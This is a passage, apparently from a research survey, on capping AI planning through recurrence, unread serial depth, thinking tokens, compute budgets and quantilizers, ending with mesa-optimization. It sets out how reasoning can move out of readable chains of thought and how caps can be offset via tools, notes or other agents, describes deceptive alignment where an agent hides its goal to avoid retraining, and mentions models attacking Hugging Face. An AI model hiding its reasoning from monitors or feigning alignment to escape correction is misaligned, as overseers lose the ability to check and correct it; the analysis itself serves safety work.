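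The Bellman calculation that a planner uses to work backward is a contraction with q = γ. If a learned evaluator carried out one round of it per loop, its k loops would work like k extra levels of search. A planner with search depth d would then have the bound

loss ≤ 2γᵈ⁺ᵏe / (1 − γ)

where e is the largest error in the estimates that the loops start from. A planner capped at one step whose evaluator runs 49 loops would have the same guarantee as a 50-step search with no loops, and the depth cap would count none of the 49. This is an idealized case, since it assumes that the network knows the effects of each action and performs the calculation exactly.

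*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) tested how much loops help a trained agent. Its policy network repeats a small transformer block up to 16 times and stops when its action probabilities barely change from one loop to the next. This rule can stop too early if the changes shrink slowly. If each change is 0.99 times the previous one, the remaining error can be 99 times the last change. The agent has no memory between moves, so any planning has to happen within a single move.

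On Sokoban puzzles, the looped agent solved about twice as many levels as a network with 16 separate blocks, which had 16 times as many parameters. A network that ran one block once learned almost nothing. Rusch and colleagues also trained versions with a fixed number of loops. Those with four or eight loops did substantially worse than the version that chose when to stop, while the one with 16 loops matched it. A loop cap can therefore reduce what an agent learns to do. The experiment does not show how an agent trained with 16 loops would behave if developers later limited it to four.

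Probes suggested that the extra loops improved the agent's plan, especially its early steps. Between loop 1 and loop 16, the probes' accuracy rose from 50% to 75% for the next push and from 30% to 45% for the fourth push, but only from 27% to 30% for the sixteenth push. As with other probes, this accuracy does not show that the agent acts on the information. In levels it solved, the agent used more loops when more pushes remained, from about six loops with one push left to more than ten with 19 left.

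The benefit mostly disappeared on tasks that need less planning. Across 20 robot-manipulation tasks, the looped agent succeeded 69.7% of the time and the larger network 68.5%.

### Several planning steps in one loop

A loop need not correspond to one planning step. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to follow links around a cycle of 16 points. The network received the links in random order and had to identify the point a given number of links from the start. The researchers knew the correct route, so they could use probes to detect when each point on it appeared in the hidden state.

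A network that ran four layers eight times usually advanced about one link per loop. On an eight-link route, a network that ran eight layers four times covered several links within a single loop. Both networks applied 32 layers in total, and halving the number of loops did not halve the length of the plan because each loop contained twice as many layers.

Sesodia and colleagues also checked whether the network used these intermediate points. They copied part of the hidden state from a run with a different starting point into the current run, then let the remaining loops finish. If they copied it late enough, the network always completed the other run's route, which shows that the hidden state controlled where the calculation went next.

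Loops also made the task easier to learn. The network with four layers and eight loops succeeded from all five random starting points, whereas a network with 32 separate layers failed from all five under the same training settings. With a lower learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights less, the 32-layer network succeeded from four of the five. Separate layers could therefore solve the task too, but training them was less reliable.

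The advantage was limited on a cycle of 32 points, where the looped network managed six links in one of three training runs, one link in another and none in the third. Sesodia and colleagues also note that Lu and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, performs one reasoning step per loop. They suggest that Huginn's training, which varied the number of loops, may partly explain the difference.

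### Hidden work behind each token

Zhou and Lu (2026) proved in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* that loops can replace written reasoning steps. They constructed a transformer that can carry out any computation a standard computer program can, with each generated token summarizing L consecutive steps. With L = 100, a calculation that would otherwise take 10,000 tokens takes 100, and a reader sees only every hundredth state. The construction requires the calculation's memory to be large enough relative to L.

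The number of thinking tokens therefore doesn't reliably measure how much serial work a looped model does. However, the theorem concerns weights Zhou and Lu designed by hand, and it assumes the input is already in the network's stored results. They ran no experiments, and they conjecture that such weights would be hard to find through ordinary training, which gives no direct guidance on the unwritten steps. Their conjecture is plausible because networks in the star-graph experiments failed to discover long plans from final answers alone.

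In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with hidden feedback across tokens. An ordinary model feeds only the chosen token back from the top of the network to the bottom. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that token carries at most about 17 bits. The new model also feeds back the whole top-layer hidden state, combined with the token.

With 1 billion parameters, the model matched or came close to ordinary models trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. Training required extra passes over some of the text, which raised computation in the largest runs by 28% to 50%. When generating text, the feedback added less than 1% overhead per token. After further training to follow instructions, one version solved 67.9% of a set of school mathematics problems with feedback and 64.5% without it. Before this further training, feedback gave no consistent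 gain on a harder set and often shortened the written reasoning. The shortening was less pronounced after the further training.

Wang and colleagues say that feedback does not change how serial depth grows during generation, while Sheffield and colleagues count feedback as a very large increase in depth. Both are right, because they measure different things. Feedback leaves the total serial depth of a long answer unchanged, but it lets information return to the bottom layer without passing through the text.

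The trained model seems to use little of this hidden depth. Wang and colleagues took four of its solutions, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to rebuild the stored results by running the finished text through the network in parallel. Three passes were enough to reproduce the model's preferred next token at 99.88% of positions. Three passes can carry information through the feedback loop across only a few tokens, so longer hidden chains apparently mattered little. Strong contraction could explain this by making the influence of earlier hidden states fade quickly. Training on harder problems might teach a model to use longer chains, so the result does not show a lasting limit.

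The feedback was also stable only under some training conditions. When training used at most two passes per text, the hidden states became unstable over longer runs. Adding three-pass examples to 3% of the training batches kept the feedback stable even after 1,000 steps. A developer can't assume that a trained loop is a contraction without testing it.

### Looping an ordinary model

Raising the loop count of a trained model usually doesn't improve its performance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, repeated the middle layers of existing language models without retraining and found that simple repetition usually reduced performance. In a tiny demonstration network, running the trained block twice increased the average squared error from 0.015 to 2.88, and running it eight times increased the error to 335. The later layers had been trained on the result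 of one run, and repetition moved the hidden state away from anything they had received in training.

Chen and colleagues did better by replacing one large update with several smaller ones meant to reach the same result, but the gains were still small. The largest they highlight is 2.64 percentage points, on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. In another model, looping four middle layers raised the average score by 0.55 points, while looping all 28 layers lowered it by almost 28 points.

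Someone who obtains the weights of an ordinary model therefore can't expect to get much deeper planning by increasing the loop count. This gives a recurrence cap some protection against tampering when the model is run, but that protection disappears if retraining a model to use loops takes little compute.

### Astra and GLM-5.4

Reports about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made recurrent depth a public issue in September 2026. An anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development told the technology publication The Information that Astra uses the technique. According to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and he did not deny that the model uses recurrence.

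Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, goes further and treats the loops as established. He reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning readable, but his quotation from Pachocki mentions only "architecture changes". OpenAI has therefore stated a limit on depth, while the details of the loop come from press reports.

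Pachocki's figure is useful because it covers depth however the model produces it. A factor of two rules out hidden feedback that multiplies depth by the number of tokens. But Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They estimate that depth in ordinary models grows by about 22% a year, so even a doubling would normally take three to four years.

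Critics worried about losing a safety check that already works. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what happened.

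Kahn reports that several experts worried more about the precedent the design might set than about its effect on Astra's own reasoning. In his response to the press report, Pachocki had said that monitoring may become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture changes, and that strengthening it is a central goal of OpenAI's research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to him that other companies might take such designs further even if OpenAI stopped there, and called for an industry standard with technical specifications.

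Raschka, a researcher who writes about language model design, thinks people have exaggerated the danger because a loop just reuses layers. His example is Nanbeige 4.2, a small open model that runs 22 layers twice, so it is about as deep as an ordinary model with 44 layers. He is right that a short loop gives no more serial steps than a taller stack, but developers can add loops without storing more weights. Raschka also lists Ouro-Thinking, which has only 2.6 billion parameters but makes four passes through its layers, for a total of 192 layers applied in sequence.

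The design of GLM-5.4 is less uncertain, because its Chinese developer, Z.ai, announced it as a looped model in November 2026. According to Inc. Russia, the model runs 28 layers of its predecessor, GLM-5, twice. On some benchmarks it used 10% to 14% fewer reasoning tokens, because part of the calculation moved from the text into the loops. The model has 750 billion parameters, according to *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (iXBT.com, 2026), and Z.ai says it is about as capable as models with 2 to 3 trillion.

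Z.ai found that models trained to loop from the start did worse than ordinary transformers given the same amount of computation, so it adapted a finished model to loop instead. In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, this noticeably improved performance and raised the total training cost by only about 10%. Retraining can therefore overcome the problem Chen and colleagues found with repeating layers in finished models. Z.ai is also studying how to give harder tasks more loops, and it plans to increase both parameters and depth in its next model.

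### Measuring unread depth before training

A limit on recurrence needs a measure that applies to different designs. Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed *NLS depth*, a specific version of opaque serial depth. "NLS" stands for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated. It measures the longest path through a model's computation between points that count as readable. For a point to count, it must meet these conditions:

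- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- Developers have not added a new kind of output, such as hidden states or invented tokens.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the outputs as another kind of data, for example as a code for its hidden states.
- Training does not adjust the outputs as if they were continuous hidden states, by passing error signals back through them.

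To calculate the depth, Sheffield and colleagues break the computation into operations that each combine two 32-bit values into one. For an ordinary transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. A network with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of about a million tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. Doubling the width raises this to only 5,580, whereas running the whole network twice raises it to 10,680.

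Hidden feedback has a far larger effect. Sheffield and colleagues calculate a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B. If a model of that size fed its hidden state back for 1,000 tokens, its depth would reach almost 2 million. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Their figure for Gemma is less than half that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, mainly because the new definition allows each operation to do more. To avoid confusion, Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies that keep their designs secret report a model's depth as a multiple of a known model's.

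Developers can determine NLS depth before training because it depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and how they plan to use the model. They don't need to test the model's capabilities or judge whether its reasoning looks honest. A company could therefore reject a design before paying to train it, and an inspector could check the decision from technical documents.

That advantage comes from ignoring some possible effects of training. If reinforcement learning makes a chain of thought unintelligible, the tokens still count as readable. A model that learns to fit several reasoning steps into one pass keeps the same depth. A shallow model can also learn from the outputs of a deeper one and gain abilities it could not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its reasoning.

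NLS depth is also a poor measure of how much computation runs in parallel. When several deeply recurrent models switch from exchanging text to exchanging hidden states, the depth may barely change, although far more unread computation is now connected. Sheffield and colleagues suggest tracking the total computation in such a group separately.

The measure sometimes counts steps that hardly matter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open language model, repeatedly rescales small groups of 16 numbers. These operations add 12,200 to its calculated depth, but they use no learned weights and could not carry out a plan. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition and suggest that companies could justify excluding such operations.

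### What a recurrence cap can limit

A recurrence cap works best against designs whose unread depth grows with the length of the text. A rule against hidden feedback and shared stores between loops would prevent increases of a thousandfold or more, and an inspector could check compliance from the architecture. A rule against all loops would achieve much less, since a developer could replace 60 layers run twice with 120 separate layers. It makes more sense to cap total unread depth and let developers choose how to use it.

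A cap on recurrence has to cover the whole period over which hidden state persists. The Sokoban agent DRC(3,3), for example, uses nine layers per move, but because it carries its hidden state between moves, a calculation can continue through 450 layers over 50 moves. Models that set their own number of loops also need a fixed maximum, because they may be able to run far more loops on a hard problem than they do on average.

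Even a well-designed recurrence cap limits only the number of serial steps a network takes in its hidden state, where they go unread. The network may fit several planning steps into one loop. Like a layer cap, a recurrence cap also doesn't limit how many options the network compares in parallel or how far into the future its stored value estimates extend.

The cap also doesn't limit written reasoning, so a model can still plan in text as far ahead as its token budget allows. People may be able to read the plan, provided the text remains a faithful and intelligible account of it.

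## Limiting thinking tokens and total compute

A cap on thinking tokens is easy to apply because software can count the tokens and stop the model's reasoning at a set number. The cap limits planning in text, which caps on layers and loops do not. It may also limit the model's capability, depending on how much the model can compute between one token and the next.

### How tokens lengthen a computation

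A transformer with 60 layers runs them in sequence before it writes a token. That token enters at the bottom layer for the next pass, which adds another 60. With 1,000 thinking tokens, a calculation can run through up to 60,000 layers in sequence, and a cap of 100 tokens reduces that limit to 6,000.

The long calculation has to go through the text, because the written token is all that an ordinary transformer passes from its top layer back to its bottom one. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, built a safety argument on this limit:

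1. The most severe risks, such as sabotage that has to go unnoticed, probably require extended planning and reasoning.
2. Such reasoning needs working memory, a place to keep intermediate results for later use.
3. In a transformer, any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to use the chain of thought as that memory.
4. Models learned language from human text, so by default people can understand what they write there.

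Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to read the chain of thought, but their argument also gives a reason to cap its length. A model that can't write down its intermediate results shouldn't be able to finish a long, unfamiliar plan.

Experiments support the third step for current models. In the star-graph tests, GPT-5.4 could follow at most seven links without writing, while much smaller models solved 20-link paths once they learned to write each point down. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* (Dhoot) reports a similar pattern across eleven models given hints with their questions. The models readily followed simple hints, but when using a hint took real computation, they wrote the computation out.

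The first step is less certain. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and expect that some dangerous actions won't, especially as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. They also expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models learn to do more of it internally.

A tight token cap is likely to leave people with less of a model's reasoning to read. Models often write out reasoning that they could do without writing it down, and they would probably drop this optional text first. Korbak and colleagues warn that penalizing the length of the chain of thought might cause a model to leave important steps out of what it writes.

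In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues tested how much a model's chain of thought helps a second model detect some property of the first model's behavior, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. The score is the share of true cases that the second model catches, multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. Catching 90% and clearing 90% scores 0.81, while guessing scores 0.25. Scores generally rose with the length of the chain of thought, and they were usually low when the second model saw only actions or a short chain. A strict token cap would therefore tend to make a system harder to oversee.

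### Larger models that write less

Developers can make up for a token cap by using a larger model. For OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of 100. *Pretraining* is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The larger models had more and wider layers. The researchers then trained all the models with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks.

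The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which roughly controls how much the model writes before answering. They measured capability by the average pass rate on graduate-level science questions, a mathematics competition and programming-contest problems. They then used 13 evaluations with 24 test environments to measure how easily a monitor could tell what each model was doing, and compared models at equal capability.

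A smaller model at high effort could match a larger model at low effort, and its reasoning was easier to monitor, but it used more total computation when it ran. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax" and suggests that developers may need to accept it in high-stakes uses.

A developer facing a token cap can make the same trade in reverse. If they have to cut a model's reasoning from 10,000 tokens to 1,000, they can switch to a larger model and recover some or all of the lost ability. The larger model would stay under the cap but do more of the work inside each pass. The experiment doesn't show whether that work is recall or planning, because its larger models both stored more results from training and had more layers to plan with.

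The result has other limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one noticeably departed from the trend of the others, possibly by chance. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks. Stored knowledge probably helps most on familiar problems, so a larger model might substitute less well for written reasoning on unfamiliar ones.

### More work in each pass

If a problem takes 140 steps, each depending on the last, a model that does one step per pass needs about 140 tokens to solve it. A model that does seven steps per pass needs about 20, provided each token can carry the information needed for the next pass. A cap of 50 tokens would stop the first model but not the second. The right cap therefore depends on how much the model can do in one pass, and that has been rising.

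OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined which parts of development raise monitorability. Among other things, it measured how well models reason without a chain of thought. According to Inc. Russia, the study covered changes in training from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining) and some changes to the architecture improved unwritten reasoning. Loops are a likely candidate for one of these changes, since Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes Astra's recurrent depth as leaving part of its reasoning unwritten.

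*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. If a model gave every correct next token a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would be 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm, which for this model would be about 0.69. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki published figures measured on the company's internal code. The last column below converts them to the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

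| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, gave the figure for the company's model in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The figure is comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test data and tokenizer.

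Models that predict text better plausibly do more reasoning that they don't write down, because some tokens, such as the answer to a sum or the winning move in a game, depend on a calculation that the text leaves out.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the two are strongly correlated, and asks every leading company to publish how perplexity relates to the length of task its models can do without writing. A correlation across successive models can't show that perplexity is the cause, because newer models differ in many other ways. Mowshowitz raises this doubt about Pachocki's account of the jump in mathematics. For a token cap the cause matters little, since a cap chosen for last year's model will be too loose for this year's in either case.

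The history of OpenAI's models suggests that the cap would have been more effective a few years ago. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. A strict token cap would have blocked much of that gain. Perplexity began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and a model benefits from this kind of improvement in every pass, however few the cap allows.

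Even a well-chosen cap has to cover more than the text labeled as thinking. A model can work through a problem in its answer, or in notes it reads later. It can also write a 30-token command that starts a program to examine a billion chess positions. To limit that work, developers need to cap computation instead of text.

### Three compute budgets

A compute cap limits the number of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a system may perform. It can apply to three different periods:

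- A cap *per decision* limits the work before each action.
- A cap *per episode* limits the work on a whole task, which may involve thousands of actions.
- A cap *on training* limits the work that produces the network's weights.

All three count operations wherever they happen. If developers measure everything the system runs, a compute cap per decision is broader than any other process limit because it covers the explicit planner, the layers and loops of the agent's networks, every thinking token and any program the agent starts.

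Examining an option takes at least one operation, so an agent limited to C operations can examine at most C options, and usually far fewer. For example, a network with a billion parameters uses roughly two billion operations per pass. With a cap of a trillion operations and one pass per option, it can score 500 options. If these were drawn at random, picking the best would amount to about 9 bits of optimization.

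However, an agent can sometimes find the best option without examining every one. Suppose a driver has to make 20 stops and can choose between two places for each, which gives 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible routes. The driver can find the shortest by working backward from the last stop, recording only the best way to continue from each place. This takes fewer than 80 additions and 40 comparisons, but picking the best of a million routes amounts to about 20 bits of selection. A cap on operations therefore bounds selection tightly only when the problem has no structure for the agent to exploit.

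A run-time cap also doesn't cover selection done during training. For the chess program of Ruoss and colleagues, a cap per decision would cover the few dozen evaluations behind each move but not the Stockfish analysis used to train the network.

### Buying back search with training

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace computation at run time. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train many agents to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained the agents with different amounts of compute, then varied how much each could search during play.

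For every tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could reach the same playing strength with about 15 times less compute at run time. This trade-off held until the search had shrunk to a single position, the minimum. At this rate, a run-time cap that cuts an agent's search by a factor of 225 does not weaken the agent if its developer uses 100 times as much compute to train it.

A factor of 100 is expensive, but the developer pays for training once and then saves on every move in every game. A company that runs a model billions of times might make this trade to save money even without a cap, and a cap gives it another reason to do so.

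Jones's rate applies to small boards with fixed rules, and later results do not give a single rate for other tasks. Snell, Lee and colleagues found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) that a language model with extra run-time compute could beat a model 14 times its size on problems the smaller model could already sometimes solve. On the hardest problems, extra run-time compute helped very little, and more pretraining worked better. OpenAI compared model size with reasoning effort and also found that one could be traded for the other, but over a limited range of tasks.

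Given these results, a cap on run-time compute still constrains some developers. A developer who can't afford more training, or who has already trained the largest practical network, has to accept a weaker agent. The cap has the least effect on developers with plenty of training compute, who are also the most likely to build dangerous systems.

Capping training compute as well would address this, but better methods can get more out of the same number of operations. Mowshowitz quotes an employee of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who posts as Tenobrus. Tenobrus considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because efficiency gains appear to drive a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Training can also draw on computation from earlier runs, as when Monroe and colleagues reused old self-play games, and a cap on the new run alone would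 leave out most of the computation behind the result.

Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. Such a limit would apply to the result of training, however efficient the training was. But OpenAI acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies that use different data, and that nobody knows the lowest score a perfect model could reach. Near that score, a small fall in perplexity could mean a large gain in ability.

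Perplexity also leaves out written reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity. A perplexity limit therefore complements a token cap, because perplexity reflects the quality of a single pass and the token cap limits the number of passes.

### Long computations from cheap decisions

A cap on compute per decision does not limit how many decisions an agent makes. An agent that is allowed a trillion operations per decision and makes one decision a second can use more than 86,000 trillion operations in a day. Those operations add up to one long computation if each decision can start from the results of the last.

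The Sokoban agent did this when it walked in loops to gain planning time. Stored notes serve the same purpose without a hidden state. Examples are Samuel's saved scores and the move record of Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer transformer.

A tool call can shift work out of the count. If the count covers only the agent's own network, sending a scheduling problem to an outside solver uses a few hundred tokens, however long the solver runs. The same applies when an agent assigns parts of a task to other agents with separate budgets.

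A cap per episode closes part of this gap by limiting the total computation across all the decisions in a task. Developers then have to define where an episode ends. If notes, saved files or retrained weights carry over, 100 short episodes can do the work of one long one. A workable rule would count the earlier computation whose results an episode uses, but for an agent built on a trained network, the total would include much of the computation used in training.

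### Limiting the result instead

All these caps limit the process an agent uses to choose. Another approach limits how far the choice can depart from ordinary behavior, however the agent makes it. Taylor (2016) proposed a way to do this in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*.

A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, the probability of each action under some trusted source of behavior, such as a person doing the same job. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the agent's goal, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and samples from that part in proportion to the base probabilities. For example, with q = 0.01 it could draw 1,000 actions from the base, keep the 10 highest-scoring, and pick one of those at random.

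The safety guarantee takes one line to derive. Write p(a) for the base probability of action a, and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Throwing away everything outside the top fraction q and rescaling the rest multiplies each remaining probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any measure of harm that is never negative. Then:

expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a)

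The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution, or 100 times when q = 0.01. If one in a million actions drawn from the base distribution would cause a catastrophe, the quantilizer's chance of causing one is at most 1 in 10,000 per choice. An agent that always took the highest-scoring action might cause a catastrophe every time if an error in its goal made a catastrophic action score highest.

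The inequality holds for every possible measure of harm, so developers don't need to know in advance which actions are dangerous. It also holds however the agent ranks the actions. Deep search, planning inside a network and flawed value estimates can all change which actions are in the top 1%, but none can make an action more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing actions gives higher expected performance with the same guarantee.

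The factor by which quantilizing can make harm more likely grows quickly when an agent makes several choices. If it quantilizes three decisions separately with q = 0.01, a harmful sequence can become 100³, or a million, times as likely as under the base distribution. To keep the factor at 100, the agent has to draw complete plans from the base and quantilize once over them. The base must then be able to produce good complete plans.

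Planning can come back in through the choice of base distribution. Random actions make a harmless but nearly useless base for most jobs, since even the best 1% accomplish little. A more useful base would be a trained policy network, perhaps one that imitates skilled people. If that network plans, its plans are already in the base distribution. With the Sokoban agent as the base, for example, most of the sampled moves would serve a route the network had worked out dozens of steps ahead, and choosing at random among the best moves would not remove that route.

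The same holds for harmful plans. If a trained base pursues a harmful plan in 1% of its samples, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could pursue one every time, so the bound gives no protection. If the base does so in one sample out of 1,000, the quantilizer could do so in up to one choice out of 10. The guarantee limits only the risk that the final selection adds to the base's own.

Checking the base is therefore the hard part. To establish with 95% confidence that it causes a catastrophe less than once in a million samples, inspectors would need about three million samples without a catastrophe, drawn from the conditions the agent will face. They would also have to recognize a harmful plan from its early steps.

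### The caps compared

The table includes the limits on layers, loops and training horizon, because developers could combine any of these with a depth cap.

| Limit | What it counts | What it bounds | How it can be offset | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search depth | Steps the explicit planner expands | How far the explicit search looks | Learned value estimates; planning inside networks | Read the code and the search log |
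| Training horizon with a strict cutoff | How far ahead rewards count in training | Which outcomes training rewards directly | Training targets or approval that already reflect later outcomes | Read the training code and trace where the targets come from |
| Layers | Layers in the network | Serial steps in one pass, if each layer runs once | Parallel methods such as path merging; more passes | Read the architecture |
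| Unread depth (loops and hidden states) | Longest chain of steps between readable points | Serial computation outside readable text | Several planning steps per loop; written reasoning | Calculate it from the architecture, training recipe and planned use |
| Thinking tokens | Tokens written before the answer | Number of passes spent on written reasoning | Larger or better base models; work in answers, notes or tools | Count the tokens |
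| Compute per decision | Operations before each action | Options examined one by one | More training; more decisions, with notes between them | Meter all hardware, including tools |
| Compute per episode | Operations over a whole task | Total run-time work on the task | More training; results carried over from other episodes | Meter all hardware and define where an episode ends |
| Training compute | Operations in a training run | Search and learning within that run | More efficient methods; data from earlier models | Audit hardware records and data sources |
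| Quantilizer | Each action's probability relative to the base | Expected harm, at most 1/q times the base's | A base that already plans; separate choices in sequence | Read the sampling rule and test the base |

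## What learned planning says about mesa-optimization

The limits compared above apply to how an agent chooses its actions, but how dangerous any uncounted planning would be also depends on what the plans are for. A *mesa-optimizer* is a learned system that searches over options using an objective represented inside it. The idea combines search with an internal objective, and people can easily mistake evidence for one of these for evidence of both.

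### What the definition includes

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training fits this definition because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well on a *base objective*, such as reward. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, the network is a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective is the *mesa-objective*.

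A system is an optimizer only if it searches for solutions itself. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Researchers therefore have to look inside a network, not just at its results, to tell whether it is a mesa-optimizer.

A mesa-optimizer is defined as a system produced by training that searches over options and ranks them by an internal objective. Discussions of risk often add that this mesa-objective differs from the base objective and that it extends beyond the current *episode*, or run of the task. A network could meet the definition without either claim being true.

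Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. A network that plans routes to red things would score perfectly in training. The difference between seeking red things and seeking doors would show only in a maze with blue doors and a red object.

An agent whose goal extends beyond the current episode can have a reason to hide that goal. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent plays five episodes on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training can change its weights only after each of the first two episodes. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the remaining three. An agent that cared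 only about the current episode would go straight to B, and training would correct it.

Hubinger and colleagues call the patient strategy *deceptive alignment*. It also requires the agent to know what training selects for and to expect the threat of modification to end. They are unsure when training would favor goals that span episodes, but think it might if tasks require planning from one episode to the next.

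### Conditions that favor internal search

Training can improve an agent by storing good heuristics in its weights, or by building a network that searches for itself at run time. Heuristics have to cover every situation the agent may meet, while a search has to deal only with the present one. Hubinger and colleagues express this tradeoff in a toy model, in which training maximizes

(P − f(x))/N + x

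Here P is the total optimization that training supplies, in bits, and N is the number of situations that each need a different policy. The network itself does x bits of search in each situation, and training uses f(x) bits to build a network that can do this. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into heuristics, spread over all N situations.

Suppose P is 200 and f(x) is x². The best amount of internal search is then one bit with two situations and ten bits with 20. These numbers are only illustrative. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifications, but it shows why varied tasks would favor internal search.

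Several of their other conditions bear on the limits discussed earlier. Penalizing running time should favor heuristics worked out in advance. Memory that lasts between steps should favor internal search, because it gives the network more time to finish searching. Training must also be able to reach the algorithm through small changes that each improve performance. In the star-graph experiments, models could carry out plans longer than any they could discover, so reaching the algorithm was the harder part.

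By this reasoning, limits on layers and hidden memory should make mesa-optimizers less likely. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that a time penalty could give any that do arise worse objectives. A network with little computation may do better by pursuing a proxy that is easier to compute than the base objective. They compare this to pain. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing 20 years later. Children don't need that calculation because they evolved to care about pain directly.

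A time penalty could also discourage deceptive alignment, since an agent that waits for a chance to defect has to spend computation looking for one. On a complex task, however, this extra computation might be small compared with what the task itself requires.

### Whether a weaker planner pushes planning inside

The condition closest to a depth cap is *hard-coded optimization*, a search procedure that developers build into the system. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the more optimization this procedure does, the less the network needs to do. A depth cap weakens the procedure, so it might make planning inside the network more useful. This inference from their argument needs two further assumptions.

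One assumption is that the planner and the network would find the same improvements. If instead an explicit planner contributes h bits that add to the network's in the toy model with 20 situations, the best amount of internal search is ten bits whatever h is. A cap would then make the agent weaker without increasing the benefit of internal search.

The result changes if the two searches overlap completely, so that only the stronger one counts:

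| Planner's contribution | Total without internal search | Total with ten bits of internal search | Better choice for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 18 | 15 | Heuristics only |
| 3 bits, after a cap | 13 | 15 | Internal search |

In this case the cap creates the incentive. Real systems probably fall between the two extremes. Leela's network looks ahead within a forward pass but still plays much better with explicit search, so the two kinds of search don't fully duplicate each other.

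The other assumption is about what the network is trained to output. If training rewards the whole system's final action, a strong planner can make internal planning unnecessary. But Leela's network is trained to predict the results of its tree search, and reproducing some of that search in one pass helps it predict them. It developed look-ahead even though it trained alongside a strong planner. With this kind of training, a tight cap on search depth could weaken the search that the network learns from and so reduce its look-ahead.

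The Sokoban agent fits the inference better, since it learned to plan without an explicit planner. But we can't tell whether it learned to plan because it lacked one without comparing it to a similar agent that had one.

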